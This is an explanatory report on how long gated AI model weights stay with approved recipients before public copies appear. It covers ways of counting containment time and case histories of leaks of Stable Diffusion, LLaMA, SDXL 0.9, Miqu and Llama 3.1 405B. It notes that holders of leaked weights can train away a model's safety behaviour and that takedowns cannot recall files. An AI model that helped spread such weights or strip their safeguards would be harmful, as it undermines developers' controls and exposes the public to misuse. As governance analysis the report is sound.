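# How long gated AI model weights stay contained before they become public

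## What a gated release is and how containment time is counted

In a gated release, an artificial intelligence (AI) developer lets only approved recipients download a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. This is more open than keeping the weights on the developer's own machines and letting people use the model only through a website or a programming interface (an API), but less open than posting the weights for anyone to download. An approved recipient may be a person or an organisation, and sources vary in which they count.

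Gated weights sometimes spread beyond the people who applied for them. In several documented cases anyone could download a copy within days or weeks, while in others the weights stayed contained for months. The best-known leak is of LLaMA, a language model that Meta offered to researchers in 2023. Comparing these cases requires counting from the same start and end events, and the choice of events changes the containment time considerably.

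### What a recipient holds

CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) defines weights as billions of numerical parameters that training adjusts until they represent the model's learned information. They are stored as files. The largest Llama 3.1 model takes up about 750 gigabytes of disk space, according to Meta's download instructions, *Getting the models*. That much data is awkward to move, but a copy works exactly as well as the original, and whoever has one can run and alter the model without the developer.

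When a customer uses a model through an interface, the developer can enforce its rules, monitor what the customer does and cut off access. Shevlane calls this arrangement structured access, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). The developer has none of these controls over a downloaded copy. Whoever holds the copy can also undo the safety training by training the model further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which over 100 experts helped to guide, gives this as one reason why the safeguards of downloadable models are easier to remove.

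Developers still share weights because outsiders can use them in ways that an interface does not allow. Outsiders can adapt a model to a language with few speakers, look for flaws that the developer missed, or run it on their own computers so that sensitive data never leaves the building. These uses are reasons to give the weights to everybody, but that would include people who would misuse them. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and describes a tension across these levels between concentrating power and mitigating risk. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) adds a distinction between gated and ungated downloads.

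In its announcement of LLaMA, Meta said it wanted other researchers to test ways of limiting bias, toxic comments and false statements in language models. It also wanted to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse", so it chose a noncommercial licence and reviewed applications from academics case by case.

Gated access can also come before a public release, as when auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) get a model early. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, lists this under staged release. Staged release is a broader idea than gated release, though. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends a version in which trusted partners first use the model through an API, so they have no weights to leak, and the developer releases the weights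 only later.

The gate matters because nobody can restore it once the weights are public. A public copy is a copy of the weights that anyone can download without the developer's approval, and a leak is the appearance of a public copy that the developer did not authorise. Hosting sites can take down the public copies they find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that this stops many casual users, but takedowns do not remove files that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. NTIA, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, likewise concluded that a developer cannot rescind access to public weights, and that people who have downloaded them can share them by other means after a platform removes them.

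### From application to download

On Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, the gate is a setting that a model's author switches on. According to the site's documentation, *Gated models*, an applicant logs in and agrees to share a username and an email address, and the author can add questions about employer, country or intended use. In *Gated Models*, a thread on the site's forum, a member of the Stanford Shah Lab says that applicants for the lab's medical models must show valid ethics training.

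The developer may then screen applicants. By default, Hugging Face approves every applicant automatically, so the gate mainly records who requested access. Such releases are therefore a poor test of containment. If the developer chooses manual approval instead, each request waits until they accept or reject it. For the Llama models on Hugging Face, Meta warns applicants that review could take up to a few days.

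Applicants also accept a licence, which can forbid them from passing the file on. Applicants know that developers care about this. In *Request for reconsideration / reset of rejected SAM 3.1 access*, a person whom Meta had refused access to SAM 3.1, an image model, asked Meta to reconsider and volunteered that the weights "will not be redistributed or exposed as a hosted service". Such a promise gives the developer grounds for complaint if it is broken, but it does not technically prevent copying.

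The last step is downloading the file. People who apply to Meta directly receive an email with a download link that expires after 24 hours or five downloads, and they can ask for a new one. On Hugging Face, the recipient downloads through a logged-in account, which the model's author can block at any time without notice. Blocking the account prevents further downloads but doesn't remove a file the recipient already has.

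Access records give only a rough count of who holds a gated model's weights. Hugging Face grants access to individual users, not to organisations, but members of the organisation that hosts a model don't have to apply unless its administrators decide otherwise. Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections* explains that an organisation can also bundle its models, so that one approval gives access to all of them, "including future ones". The access report that a model's author can download lists the dates of each request and decision, but not whether the user ever downloaded the weights.

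### Choosing the clock

Take an invented release. The developer opens the gate on day 0 and approves the first applicant on day 3. On day 8 a recipient passes the file privately to somebody without approval. On day 10 a public link appears, and on day 30 the developer releases the weights officially. How long did containment last? Two possible starts and three possible ends give six answers, in days:

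| Clock starts | Ends at private handover (day 8) | Ends at public link (day 10) | Ends at official release (day 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate opens (day 0) | 8 | **10** | 30 |
| First approval (day 3) | 5 | 7 | 27 |

The longest answer is six times the shortest, even though nobody disputes what happened. In the rest of this report, containment time means the time from the opening of the gated release to the first public copy. In this example, it is 10 days.

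This choice is mostly practical. Developers tend to announce gated releases, and a public link usually leaves a dated trace. Approval dates, by contrast, are in the developer's own records, and outsiders can't learn of a private handover unless someone tells them.

Containment time counted this way is best read as an upper limit on how long the weights stayed with approved recipients. Starting on day 0 includes three days when no recipient had the file to leak. Those three days are almost a third of a ten-day containment but under 2% of a six-month one, so fast leaks look a little slower than they were. Ending on day 10 ignores two days when an unapproved person already had the weights, and day 8 would be the more relevant date for anyone worried about a particular hostile government or laboratory. The end date is also based on the first public copy that somebody reported, which may not have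 been the first one posted.

The 30-day figure instead measures how long the developer kept the gate in place. A developer could truthfully describe a month-long research phase even if anyone could download the model for most of that month. When a developer sends weights to business customers without announcing the release, there is no opening date to look up, so any containment time rests on an estimate.

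### How weights become public

An approved recipient can post the file or give it to someone who does. This is the failure a gate exists to prevent, and the one where it should matter how many recipients are approved and who they are.

Theft from the developer bypasses the gate. An intruder or an employee takes the weights from the developer's own systems, regardless of how many outsiders have been approved for access. As of December 2025, there was no confirmed, publicly documented case of model weight theft, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The same passage mentions leakage separately from theft, so leaks by recipients do not contradict it. A thief may also have good reason to keep the weights private, and a theft that produces no public copy does not count as a leak here.

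Weights could also become public by mistake. In March 2026, a default setting in Anthropic's content management system made uploaded files public and exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). The documents included drafts of a blog post about an unreleased model, but no weights. A wrong setting on a storage folder would expose weights in the same way.

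A public copy made by any of these routes is a leak, because the developer did not authorise it. Only a leak by a recipient provides much evidence about the gate, but people who post download links seldom explain where the file came from.

Other public copies of gated models are legitimate. Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* allows licensees to distribute copies as long as they include a notice of the licence. In *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, another Hugging Face forum thread, a user who had waited a long time for Meta's approval of Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models was advised to use ungated versions uploaded by a third party, Unsloth. Counting those uploads as leaks would be wrong, because the developer's licence permits them.

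The developer can also publish the weights itself, and the distribution channel does not show whether it did. According to NTIA, Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a protocol in which users share pieces of a file directly with one another. Someone who found the download without context could easily have mistaken it for a leak.

The arrival of a rival model of similar ability is a different event from the original weights becoming public. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reported a warning by the NSA, CISA and the FBI that China-based companies are distilling American models, which means collecting a model's outputs and using them to train another model. The new model may behave much like the original, but it has its own weights, and its makers need never have held the original file, so the gate may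 still have worked. Competitors can also catch up by ordinary research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks. That gap affects how much a developer gains from containment, since a secret loses value once others have something as good, but it doesn't measure how long recipients kept the file to themselves.

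An exact copy is easy to recognise in principle. Meta's download script uses a program that computes a short fingerprint of a file, and identical files have identical fingerprints. This test misses quantised copies, which store the weights at lower precision so that the file is smaller and runs on cheaper hardware. A quantised copy has a different fingerprint, but it still counts as a copy because it derives from the original weights.

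### Releases that have not leaked

Some gated releases end without a leak because the developer publishes the weights. For others, nobody has yet found a public copy. Statisticians call both kinds of case censored, because observation stops before a leak is seen and only a minimum containment time is known. If no link had appeared on day 10 in the example above, the official release on day 30 would make it a censored case, with a containment time of at least 30 days.

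Leaving out these cases because they have no leak date makes containment look shorter than it is. Suppose there are five gated releases. Three leak, after 5, 10 and 15 days. The developer of the fourth publishes the weights after 180 days, and the fifth has gone 365 days with no public copy. The average is 10 days for the three leaks alone but at least 115 days for all five releases, because the two censored cases add 545 days in which nothing leaked. The median (the middle value) rises only from 10 days to 15. Two of the five releases are still contained on day 20, but the leaks alone would suggest that no release stays contained that long.

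Counting only releases that leaked makes containment look shorter than it was. The list includes a release that leaks in a week but omits one that would have leaked on day 200 had the developer not published the weights on day 180. Recording day 180 as the leak date also understates containment time, because the weights had not leaked by then.

Dividing the total time observed by the number of leaks gives one leak for every 192 days of gated release, or one for every 10 days if the censored cases are left out. This calculation assumes a steady risk, but the risk in these invented figures does not look steady. All the leaks come in the first 15 days, and the two remaining releases then run for a combined 515 more days without a leak.

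Standard methods for censored data also assume that the reason observation ended is unrelated to the risk of a leak. That is doubtful for weights, because a developer who hears that a file is circulating privately may publish early, and the case is then recorded as a success for the gate. "None found so far" is even weaker evidence of containment, because it depends on whether anyone is looking. Adding the known censored cases doesn't fully correct the list, since a small research model that stayed with its approved recipients made no news and may never have been noticed by whoever compiles the cases.

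## Research releases that leaked within weeks: Stable Diffusion, LLaMA and SDXL 0.9

Three models released only to researchers leaked within about two weeks of release: the image model Stable Diffusion in August 2022, Meta's language model LLaMA in March 2023 and the image model SDXL 0.9 in July 2023. Stability AI, the startup behind both image models, had promised from the outset to publish the weights for everyone soon. Meta had made no such promise about LLaMA, whose access restriction had no planned end.

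### Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion generates pictures from written descriptions. Researchers at LMU Munich and the company Runway led the work, and Stability AI trained the model on its own computing cluster. Stability AI presented researcher access as the first stage of the release in its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. Hugging Face would host the weights for people who got access, and a public release would follow "soon".

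Recipients had to accept a research licence that Rombach (2022), in *stable diffusion*, added to the project's code repository. The licence allowed research use only and forbade recipients to pass on the weights, directly or indirectly, without the authors' consent. Rombach, one of the two lead developers, offered three checkpoints, which are versions of the weights saved at different points in training. On the repository's front page, the developers invited academic researchers to request access and called the arrangement "an experiment in safe and community-driven publication". They added that they were working on a public release with a more permissive licence.

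Stable Diffusion's research release began between 10 and 14 August 2022. The history of *stable-diffusion-v-1-3-original* (2022) shows that CompVis, the Munich research group, created this Hugging Face repository for the latest of the three checkpoints on 10 August, so nobody could have downloaded that checkpoint there earlier. The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website* (2022) includes an article of 14 August that reports the announcement. On 18 August, ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) placed the research release in the previous week. Counting from 10 August gives an upper limit on the containment time.

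ETCentric reported that "just over a thousand researchers" had received the code, which is the only recipient count for any of the three releases. The code was already public, so ETCentric presumably meant the weights. The count comes from the first days of gated access, and Stability AI may have approved more people before the public release. The company's launch announcement also mentions over 10,000 beta testers, but they used the model on Stability AI's servers and had no file to leak.

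The weights were small enough to share easily. The model-sharing site Civitai (2023) puts Stable Diffusion 1.4 at about 890 million parameters, and the research checkpoints, which belong to the same series, should be about as large. That is 1.8 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter or 3.6 at four, although some of the project's files held two sets of weights and were larger. According to Stability AI, the model ran on consumer graphics cards with under 10 gigabytes of memory, so anyone with a good gaming computer could use a leaked copy.

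The leak date is much less certain than the opening date. Mind Matters' *New Text-to-Art Image Generator Easier to Misuse, Critics Say* quotes a 24 August TechCrunch article by Kyle Wiggers, which said the model had "leaked early" on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The quoted passage gives no day. AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* is dated 17 August, but the entry relies on that one TechCrunch article and is mainly about 4chan users who made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities. If 17 August is the date of the deepfakes, the model presumably leaked that day or earlier, since the users needed the weights to make them.

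Alternatively, an editor at the database may have arrived at 17 August by counting back a week from 24 August, because TechCrunch described the model's uptake "in its first week". In that case, the date is not evidence about the leak.

The date when gated access ended is more certain. Stability AI released the model to the public on 22 August, according to *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (Willison, 2022). The leak came before that, so the weights stayed contained for less than 12 days, or for seven days if gated access began on 10 August and the database has the right leak date.

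None of these accounts identifies the person who posted the file. An approved researcher seems the most likely source, since about a thousand had just received access, but people at the several organisations that built the model also had the weights.

Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's chief executive, called the leak "unfortunate" and said the company was working with ethicists on ways to release the model responsibly. The release then went ahead. Sharing the file had breached the research licence only days earlier, but *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License* (Esser, 2022) replaced that licence with one dated 22 August that lets anyone redistribute the weights if they pass on its restrictions on harmful uses.

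### LLaMA

Meta opened applications for LLaMA on 24 February 2023. It invited academics and people in government, civil society and industry research laboratories to apply (Meta, 2023). The company had gated an earlier language model, OPT-175B, in a similar way. Applicants for LLaMA filled in an online form, and Meta sent a download link to those it approved.

About a week later, a 4chan user posted a torrent. The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* both date the post to Friday, 3 March. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* puts it at about 9:45 pm Indian time on Thursday, 2 March. Time zones don't explain the difference, because it was then Thursday morning in the United States. The American outlets may have dated the leak from when it began to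 spread, or one of the reports may be wrong. Containment lasted seven days by the usual date and six by the earlier one.

Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaker had left a unique identifier code, meant for tracking down leakers, in the leaked model. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who helped spread the model, partly supports this in the transcript of his interview with The Verge (shawwn, 2023). While waiting for the torrent, which would take more than 16 hours to download, he looked through the files that had already arrived and found a working download link to Meta's servers. He took it to be the link that Meta had sent to the leaker, who had included it by accident. He told other people about it, and Meta switched it off within two hours.

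According to Presser, the torrent contained a stray download link that could identify the recipient, not a mark hidden in the weights. The Verge reported that Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared the leaked version with the one Meta distributed and confirmed that they matched. A match would be surprising if Meta had altered each recipient's copy to make it traceable, although The Verge does not describe how he compared the two versions.

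Presser thought Meta could find the leaker by checking the link against a list of the links it had sent out. This was a guess about how Meta's approval process worked, but a reasonable one. It is unclear whether Meta did this, because it refused to answer The Verge's questions about where the leak came from. Because of the link, LLaMA is still the best evidence of the three cases that a recipient's copy got out. A thief inside Meta would have had little reason to use a link meant for an applicant, and Presser did not think a Meta employee was responsible.

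Meta's screening did not keep out every user of 4chan, where the LLaMA leak appeared. *Runaway LLaMA*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, describes a chatbot that Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user, built from the 13-billion-parameter version. Ortega said he had downloaded his copy legitimately.

LLaMA came in four sizes: 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Meta's announcement lists no file sizes, but at two bytes per parameter the four models total about 236 gigabytes, more than 60 times the higher estimate for Stable Diffusion. As a rough check, Presser reported that he downloaded from Meta at 220 megabytes a second and was experimenting with the model within about half an hour, which is enough time to download just under 400 gigabytes. The full set would fit within that limit at two bytes per parameter but not at four, which would need 472 gigabytes.

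The first torrent may have been smaller than that. Analytics India Magazine reported that it held only the smallest and largest versions, which would be about 144 gigabytes, while DeepLearning.AI wrote that it held the entire package. Even 144 gigabytes is a large download, but the leak still spread within days.

There is no public figure for how many people Meta had approved for access to LLaMA by 3 March 2023. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg dated 6 June 2023, US senators Blumenthal and Hawley (2023) asked how many researchers Meta had approved and how it had vetted them. VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter.

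When Meta announced Llama 2 in July 2023, it reported more than 100,000 requests for access to the first LLaMA, but did not say how many it had granted (Meta, 2023). It had also received those requests over nearly five months, including more than four months after the leak had made the model famous. The number of recipients on 3 March could therefore have been orders of magnitude below 100,000, and any leak rate calculated from 100,000 would be wrong by the same factor.

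Meta defended its gated release while trying to remove the leaked copies. A spokesperson acknowledged to Vice, in *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but said "we believe the current release strategy allows us to balance responsibility and openness". Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* that Meta would not stop its open research practices.

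Meta also sent takedown requests to the code-hosting site GitHub and to Hugging Face. GitHub took a user's copy offline after Meta described it as an unauthorised distribution. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, warned users against uploading the weights.

These efforts did not contain the model. After Meta disabled the stray link, Presser took 90 minutes to copy everything to a commercial storage service, and his post announcing the new copy had more than 140,000 views by the time of the interview. Someone also asked Meta, on its GitHub page, to add the torrent to the official instructions to "save bandwidth".

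The leaked model became popular with developers, who liked that it was free and very capable, according to Fortune (2024). Four and a half months after the leak, Meta published Llama 2 for research and commercial use. Fortune reports that Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's AI research, believed an open release would improve Llama 2 faster and at lower cost. That reason would have applied without the leak, though Fortune's account doesn't rule out that the leak also pushed Meta to open its models.

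### SDXL 0.9

SDXL 0.9 was a larger image model that Stability AI intended to gate only temporarily. In the announcement, the company told researchers to apply on Hugging Face with an academic email address. Access was for research only, during "a limited period to collect feedback", and the company planned to publish the finished version 1.0 in mid-July. The model's Hugging Face page listed the terms of the *SDXL 0.9 Research License Agreement* under the heading "Researcher Early Access".

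Stability AI began offering gated access to the SDXL 0.9 weights on or about 22 June 2023. That date fits its announcement, which promised API access "this Monday, 26th June". People without the weights could use the model from the first day through Clipdrop, Stability AI's image service.

Stability AI did not publish how many recipients it approved. It said nearly 7,000 people had tried an earlier beta version on the chat platform Discord, but like Stable Diffusion's beta testers, they did not receive weights by taking part. The weights probably went to a wider group than the academic email requirement suggests. Civitai wrote that a number of testers and "community creators" had the model early, and some of them may not have had an academic email address.

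According to Stability AI, the base model of SDXL 0.9 had 3.5 billion parameters, and the full pipeline, which adds a second model to refine the image, had 6.6 billion. Civitai's guide lists 6.6 billion for the refiner alone, which looks like a misreading of the announcement. By Stability AI's figures, the full pipeline's weights take up about 13 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and 26 at four. SDXL 0.9 was several times larger than Stable Diffusion but could run on a consumer graphics card with eight gigabytes of memory.

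SDXL 0.9 most likely leaked on Thursday, 6 July. It leaked no later than 7 July, because the first version of Civitai's guide, dated that day, evidently already included the news that the model was on torrent sites. The weights therefore stayed contained for about 14 days. Civitai had uploaded a copy but said it would not give users access until Stability AI authorised it. It also warned that some files in circulation were malware posing as SDXL.

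Some people were still waiting at the official gate. In Hugging Face's *please hurry* (2023), a discussion thread on the model's page, a user wrote on 7 July: "cmon release it already." They didn't have to wait long. Civitai recorded what happened next:

- On 9 July, anyone could download SDXL 0.9 from Hugging Face, still under the research licence. Civitai had seen no official announcement of the change.
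- On 11 July, downloads again required an application, but Stability AI accepted every applicant.

After 11 July, anyone who gave their name and agreed to the licence could download the weights. Stability AI's reason for opening the gate on 9 July is unclear. The leak is the natural explanation, since there was little point in refusing people a file they could get elsewhere. But the quiet opening and partial reversal would also fit a mistake in the gate's settings. If it was a mistake, the gate would have failed within three weeks even without a leak.

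Stability AI released SDXL 1.0 on 26 July, later than planned. Civitai had first expected it on 18 July, then warned that the release that day might be a version between 0.9 and 1.0.

### What a leak costs when publication is already planned

When a developer has already announced a public release, a leak mostly just makes the weights available earlier. Stable Diffusion's leak gave unapproved people the weights less than 12 days early. SDXL 0.9 leaked about three days before Stability AI opened access to it and 20 days before the release of version 1.0. Since the developer was about to give up control of the weights anyway, people who intended to misuse them could have simply waited.

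The developer can still use those days to finish the model, collect feedback and prepare safeguards. For the public release of Stable Diffusion, Esser added a filter for explicit images and an invisible watermark that helps viewers recognise the pictures as machine-made. Anyone using the leaked weights with the earlier code had neither, but the loss was modest because users could disable the filter even in the official package, as Mind Matters noted.

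A leak also gives an advantage to people who ignore the rules. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop that LLaMA had ended up "in the worst place of all", relatively closed to the public but available to any malicious person who looked for it. DeepLearning.AI gave the example of Stanford researchers who had built a chatbot called Alpaca from LLaMA and held back its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. People who got LLaMA through the torrent did not hold back in this way. For Stable Diffusion, this advantage ended with the public release on 22 August, but Meta had set no date for a public release of LLaMA.

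It is harder to say how much harm the imbalance did. Blumenthal and Hawley complained that LLaMA would write a letter in which a fraudster poses as someone's son and asks for money, which OpenAI's ChatGPT refused to do. They argued that Meta should have foreseen that the model would spread. But The Verge quoted the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who said that despite predictions of a wave of malicious use of language models, there were no documented cases. Both positions date from the first months after the leak, which was too early to settle the matter.

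Stella Biderman, who directed the AI research laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that most people lacked the hardware to run the largest LLaMA. The smaller versions were already becoming easier to run. Analytics India Magazine reported that users got a quantised copy running on a single consumer graphics card over the first weekend.

Biderman was more worried about trust. She said that leaks make companies and the public more adversarial and make it "harder for people to release things". This hurts future researchers who want access. The harm should be smaller when the developer has already announced a public release, since a developer whose model leaks a week early has less to resent.

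Announcing a public release in advance may make a leak more or less likely. People without access have less reason to seek a leaked copy if they can get an official one in two weeks. But a recipient may feel that posting the file does little harm, and the developer has less reason to track down whoever posted it. Stability AI's two models leaked even though the company had promised to publish them, so such a promise does not always prevent leaks. Two cases from one company are too few to tell whether it encourages them.

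These releases also provide little evidence of how long gated weights can stay contained. Stability AI ended gated access to Stable Diffusion after less than two weeks and planned to end it for SDXL 0.9 after about a month, so neither model's weights could have stayed contained for many months even if every recipient had kept them private. LLaMA's gated access had no planned end, but its weights leaked after a week.

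In the table, a question mark follows every uncertain figure. The sizes are estimates from parameter counts.

| | Stable Diffusion | LLaMA | SDXL 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate opens | 10 August 2022 (?); 14 August at the latest | 24 February 2023 | 22 June 2023 (?) |
| Approved recipients at the time of the leak | Just over 1,000 (?) | No public figure | No public figure |
| Size of the weights | 2 to 4 GB (?) | 236 GB (?) | 13 to 26 GB (?) |
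| First public copy | 17 August 2022 (?); before 22 August | 3 March 2023 (?); 2 March in one report | 6 July 2023 (?); 7 July at the latest |
| Containment time | 7 days (?); under 12 | 7 days (?); 6 from the earlier date | 14 days (?) |
| Developer opens access to everyone | 22 August 2022 | No date announced | Version 0.9 on 9 July 2023 (?); version 1.0 on 26 July |
| Time from leak to open access | 5 days (?) | Not applicable | 3 days (?) to the opening of 0.9; 20 days (?) to version 1.0 |

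## Leaks from early customers and release preparations: Miqu and Llama 3.1 405B

Developers also give weights to customers, cloud companies and hosting sites under private agreements, and some of these copies have leaked too. In January 2024, a customer's employee posted a model belonging to the French company Mistral AI. In July 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B appeared online a day before its official release. In August 2025, files for OpenAI's gpt-oss models were briefly visible on Hugging Face before the launch, but it is unclear whether anyone downloaded the weights.

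In all three cases, the date when outsiders first received the weights is unknown. Only the Mistral model's containment time has a known upper limit.

### Miqu

On or about 28 January 2024, a user named "Miqu Dev" posted a language model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, according to VentureBeat. An anonymous 4chan user, possibly the same person, posted a link to it that day. The poster did not say who made the model but noted that it took the same prompt format as Mistral's models. Maxime Labonne, a machine learning scientist at JP Morgan, wondered whether the name stood for "Mistral quantized".

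Miqu attracted interest because it was unusually good. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that it matched or beat Mixtral, the best model Mistral had made public, in most early tests by users. On one benchmark it beat every language model except OpenAI's GPT-4. Some users suspected that Mistral had posted it as a stunt, because the company had released Mixtral by torrent with little explanation.

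Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model. Readers were discussing his post by 31 January under Slashdot's *Mistral Confirms New Open Source AI Model Nearing GPT-4 Performance* (2024), so it took about three days to establish whose model it was. VentureBeat and The Decoder both rely on Mensch for the identity of the leaker, so the account has only one source. It is believable, though, because a company gains little by falsely claiming that a customer leaked its model.

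Mensch did not explain how Mistral knew where the leak came from. If Mistral had put a different watermark (a hidden mark) in each customer's file, it could have looked up whose copy had leaked. But the watermark may only have shown that the model was Mistral's, and the customer may have admitted the leak. Either way, the watermark did not stop the employee from posting the file.

Mensch's post also has the only clue to how long the weights stayed contained. He wrote that Mistral had trained the model from Meta's Llama 2 so that it could quickly begin working with customers, and that pretraining "finished on the day of Mistral 7B release". Mistral 7B, the company's first language model, came out on 27 September 2023, so no customer could have received the finished model before then. The weights therefore stayed contained for at most about 123 days, from that date to 28 January.

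The true figure is probably lower. After pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further to respond to instructions. The leaked copy had a prompt format for instructions, so Mistral had evidently done some of this work before handing it over. The company also had to agree terms with each customer and deliver the files. Containment lasted 88 days if the first customer received the model on 1 November, 58 days if it was 1 December, and 27 days if it was 1 January.

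The employee could have posted the file within days of the first delivery. The 123 days measure how long the model had existed when it leaked, and it may have spent much of that time on Mistral's own machines. Miqu is therefore poor evidence that paying customers keep weights private for longer than the researchers who received LLaMA, which leaked after a week.

The number of recipients is just as uncertain. Mensch mentioned "a few selected customers" but also said that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly", which is hard to reconcile with so few recipients. Perhaps a few customers in October had become many by January. Or "openly" may mean that Mistral let customers run the model on their own machines with few restrictions, and the number could have stayed small. Mensch also had a reason to say "openly", because a leak looks less like a security failure if the company was never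 guarding the model closely.

Even if the exact number of customers were known, it would still be unclear how many people could have leaked the file. Suppose that Mistral had five customers, each with 20 employees who could open the file, and that they all had it for the full 123 days. Multiplying recipients by days gives 615 recipient-days if each company counts as one recipient and 12,300 if each employee does. The leak rate per recipient-day would therefore be 20 times lower when counting employees.

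Mensch left a comment on the Hugging Face page suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution". Mistral did not try to get the file removed, and The Decoder saw no sign that it planned to. A takedown would have achieved little by then, because another user had already converted the quantised copy back into an unquantised format. This does not restore the lost precision, but it makes the model easier to train further. Labonne expected improved versions to beat GPT-4 "pretty soon".

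Mistral also had less reason to worry about the leak because, according to Mensch, the model was old and the company had made good progress since. But Miqu had outperformed Mistral Medium, a newer and stronger model, in some of the tests that The Decoder describes, so the leaked file was still useful.

### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024 in three sizes, the largest with 405 billion parameters. On 22 July, AINews (2024), a newsletter that summarises online discussion of AI, reported that the family was "leaking like a sieve". It listed weights, evaluation results and the model card, which describes how a model was trained and what it is for. GenAI360's release-day newsletter, *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked*, also dates the leak to 22 July and says the download was on 4chan. Chinese accounts date it to the early morning of 23 July, when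 it was still 22 July in the United States.

Two reports give different sizes for the download but probably describe the same files. Wallstreetcn's *Meta's Llama-3.1-405B leaked, available for download, outperforming GPT-4o!* (2024) gives 763.84 gigabytes, and GenAI360 gives almost 820. Some programs count a gigabyte as one billion bytes and others as 2³⁰ bytes, which is about 1.074 billion, and 763.84 of the larger unit equals 820.2 of the smaller.

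That size is about right for the real model. At two bytes per parameter, 405 billion parameters take up 810 gigabytes, which leaves some 10 gigabytes for anything else in the folder. A matching size does not prove the files genuine, since a hoaxer could have made a file just as large. Di Ferrante had compared the leaked LLaMA files with the official weights, but neither outlet reported doing so for this download. Still, a fake would have been easy to expose a day later, when Meta published the originals.

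How the weights got out is much less certain. The usual explanation is that somebody preparing for the launch left a Hugging Face repository public. Wallstreetcn wrote that the files had first appeared on Hugging Face and the repository had since disappeared. GenAI360 called the leak accidental, but put the word in quotation marks and named no source. NewBeeNLP's *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta's Newest LLM* adds that the owner "apparently" failed to make the repository private in time.

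None of these accounts identifies the owner, quotes anyone who saw the repository, or includes a statement from Meta or Hugging Face. A forgotten privacy setting is plausible, because a hosting site needs the files before launch day and a single setting controls who can see them, but it remains a rumour. If it is true, the failure would differ depending on whether the owner worked for Meta or for one of its partners.

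The evidence connects Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, only to the leaked benchmark scores, which show how good a model is but don't let anyone run it. Wallstreetcn traced the scores to Azure's GitHub pages, and some people took this as a sign that the leak was real. NewBeeNLP mentions the deleted GitHub repository and the 763.84-gigabyte download in the same sentence, which could leave the impression that Microsoft had exposed the weights.

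Wallstreetcn also asked whether Meta had leaked the model on purpose, and claimed that Meta had done the same with LLaMA the year before. The LLaMA files contained a download link that seemed to belong to an approved applicant, which makes it unlikely that Meta leaked LLaMA deliberately. There is no evidence either way for Llama 3.1, but Meta had little to gain from a leak because the official launch was about to bring it publicity.

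The leak gave downloaders a lead of about a day at most. Wallstreetcn reported a download speed of around 14 megabytes a second, at which the files would take more than 16 hours to download. Many people who started on the evening of 22 July would have finished after the official release.

Few of them could have used the model, because it needed several data-centre graphics chips. Wallstreetcn reported that even a copy quantised to five bits would be too large for consumer cards. Based on the parameter count, that copy would take up about 253 gigabytes. The model's size did not prevent people from sharing the leaked weights.

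Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama* describes Meta's strategy as giving away what competitors such as OpenAI charge for. Meta had already decided to publish the weights, and the leak made them public hours early. The Stable Diffusion leak also preceded a planned release, but by days.

Several outsiders must already have had the weights on 22 July, though the exact number is unknown. AINews called the release a well-coordinated launch across nearly every inference provider (the companies that run models for paying users). One of them, Groq, had a demonstration ready on launch day. A provider can't offer a model of this size on launch day without receiving the weights beforehand and testing them on its machines. The date of the first delivery isn't public, so the containment time could be days or many weeks.

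### OpenAI's gpt-oss files

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI launched gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first language models with public weights since GPT-2. Four days earlier, Daws (2025) had reported in *Leak suggests OpenAIs open-source AI model release is imminent* that people had found traces of both. The full text, which TAO Daily reposted, describes screenshots of several model repositories on accounts whose members included OpenAI staff. The repositories had already been deleted. A leaked configuration file described a model with 128 "experts" (sub-networks that specialise during training), four of which are active at a time.

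The configuration file was genuine, or at least accurate. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) gives the same numbers for the larger model. OpenAI also used the episode in a launch demonstration, in which a user tells the model that "some details about you have leaked" and asks it to find out how many experts it has. The word "details" fits a configuration file, and OpenAI did not say that the weights had leaked.

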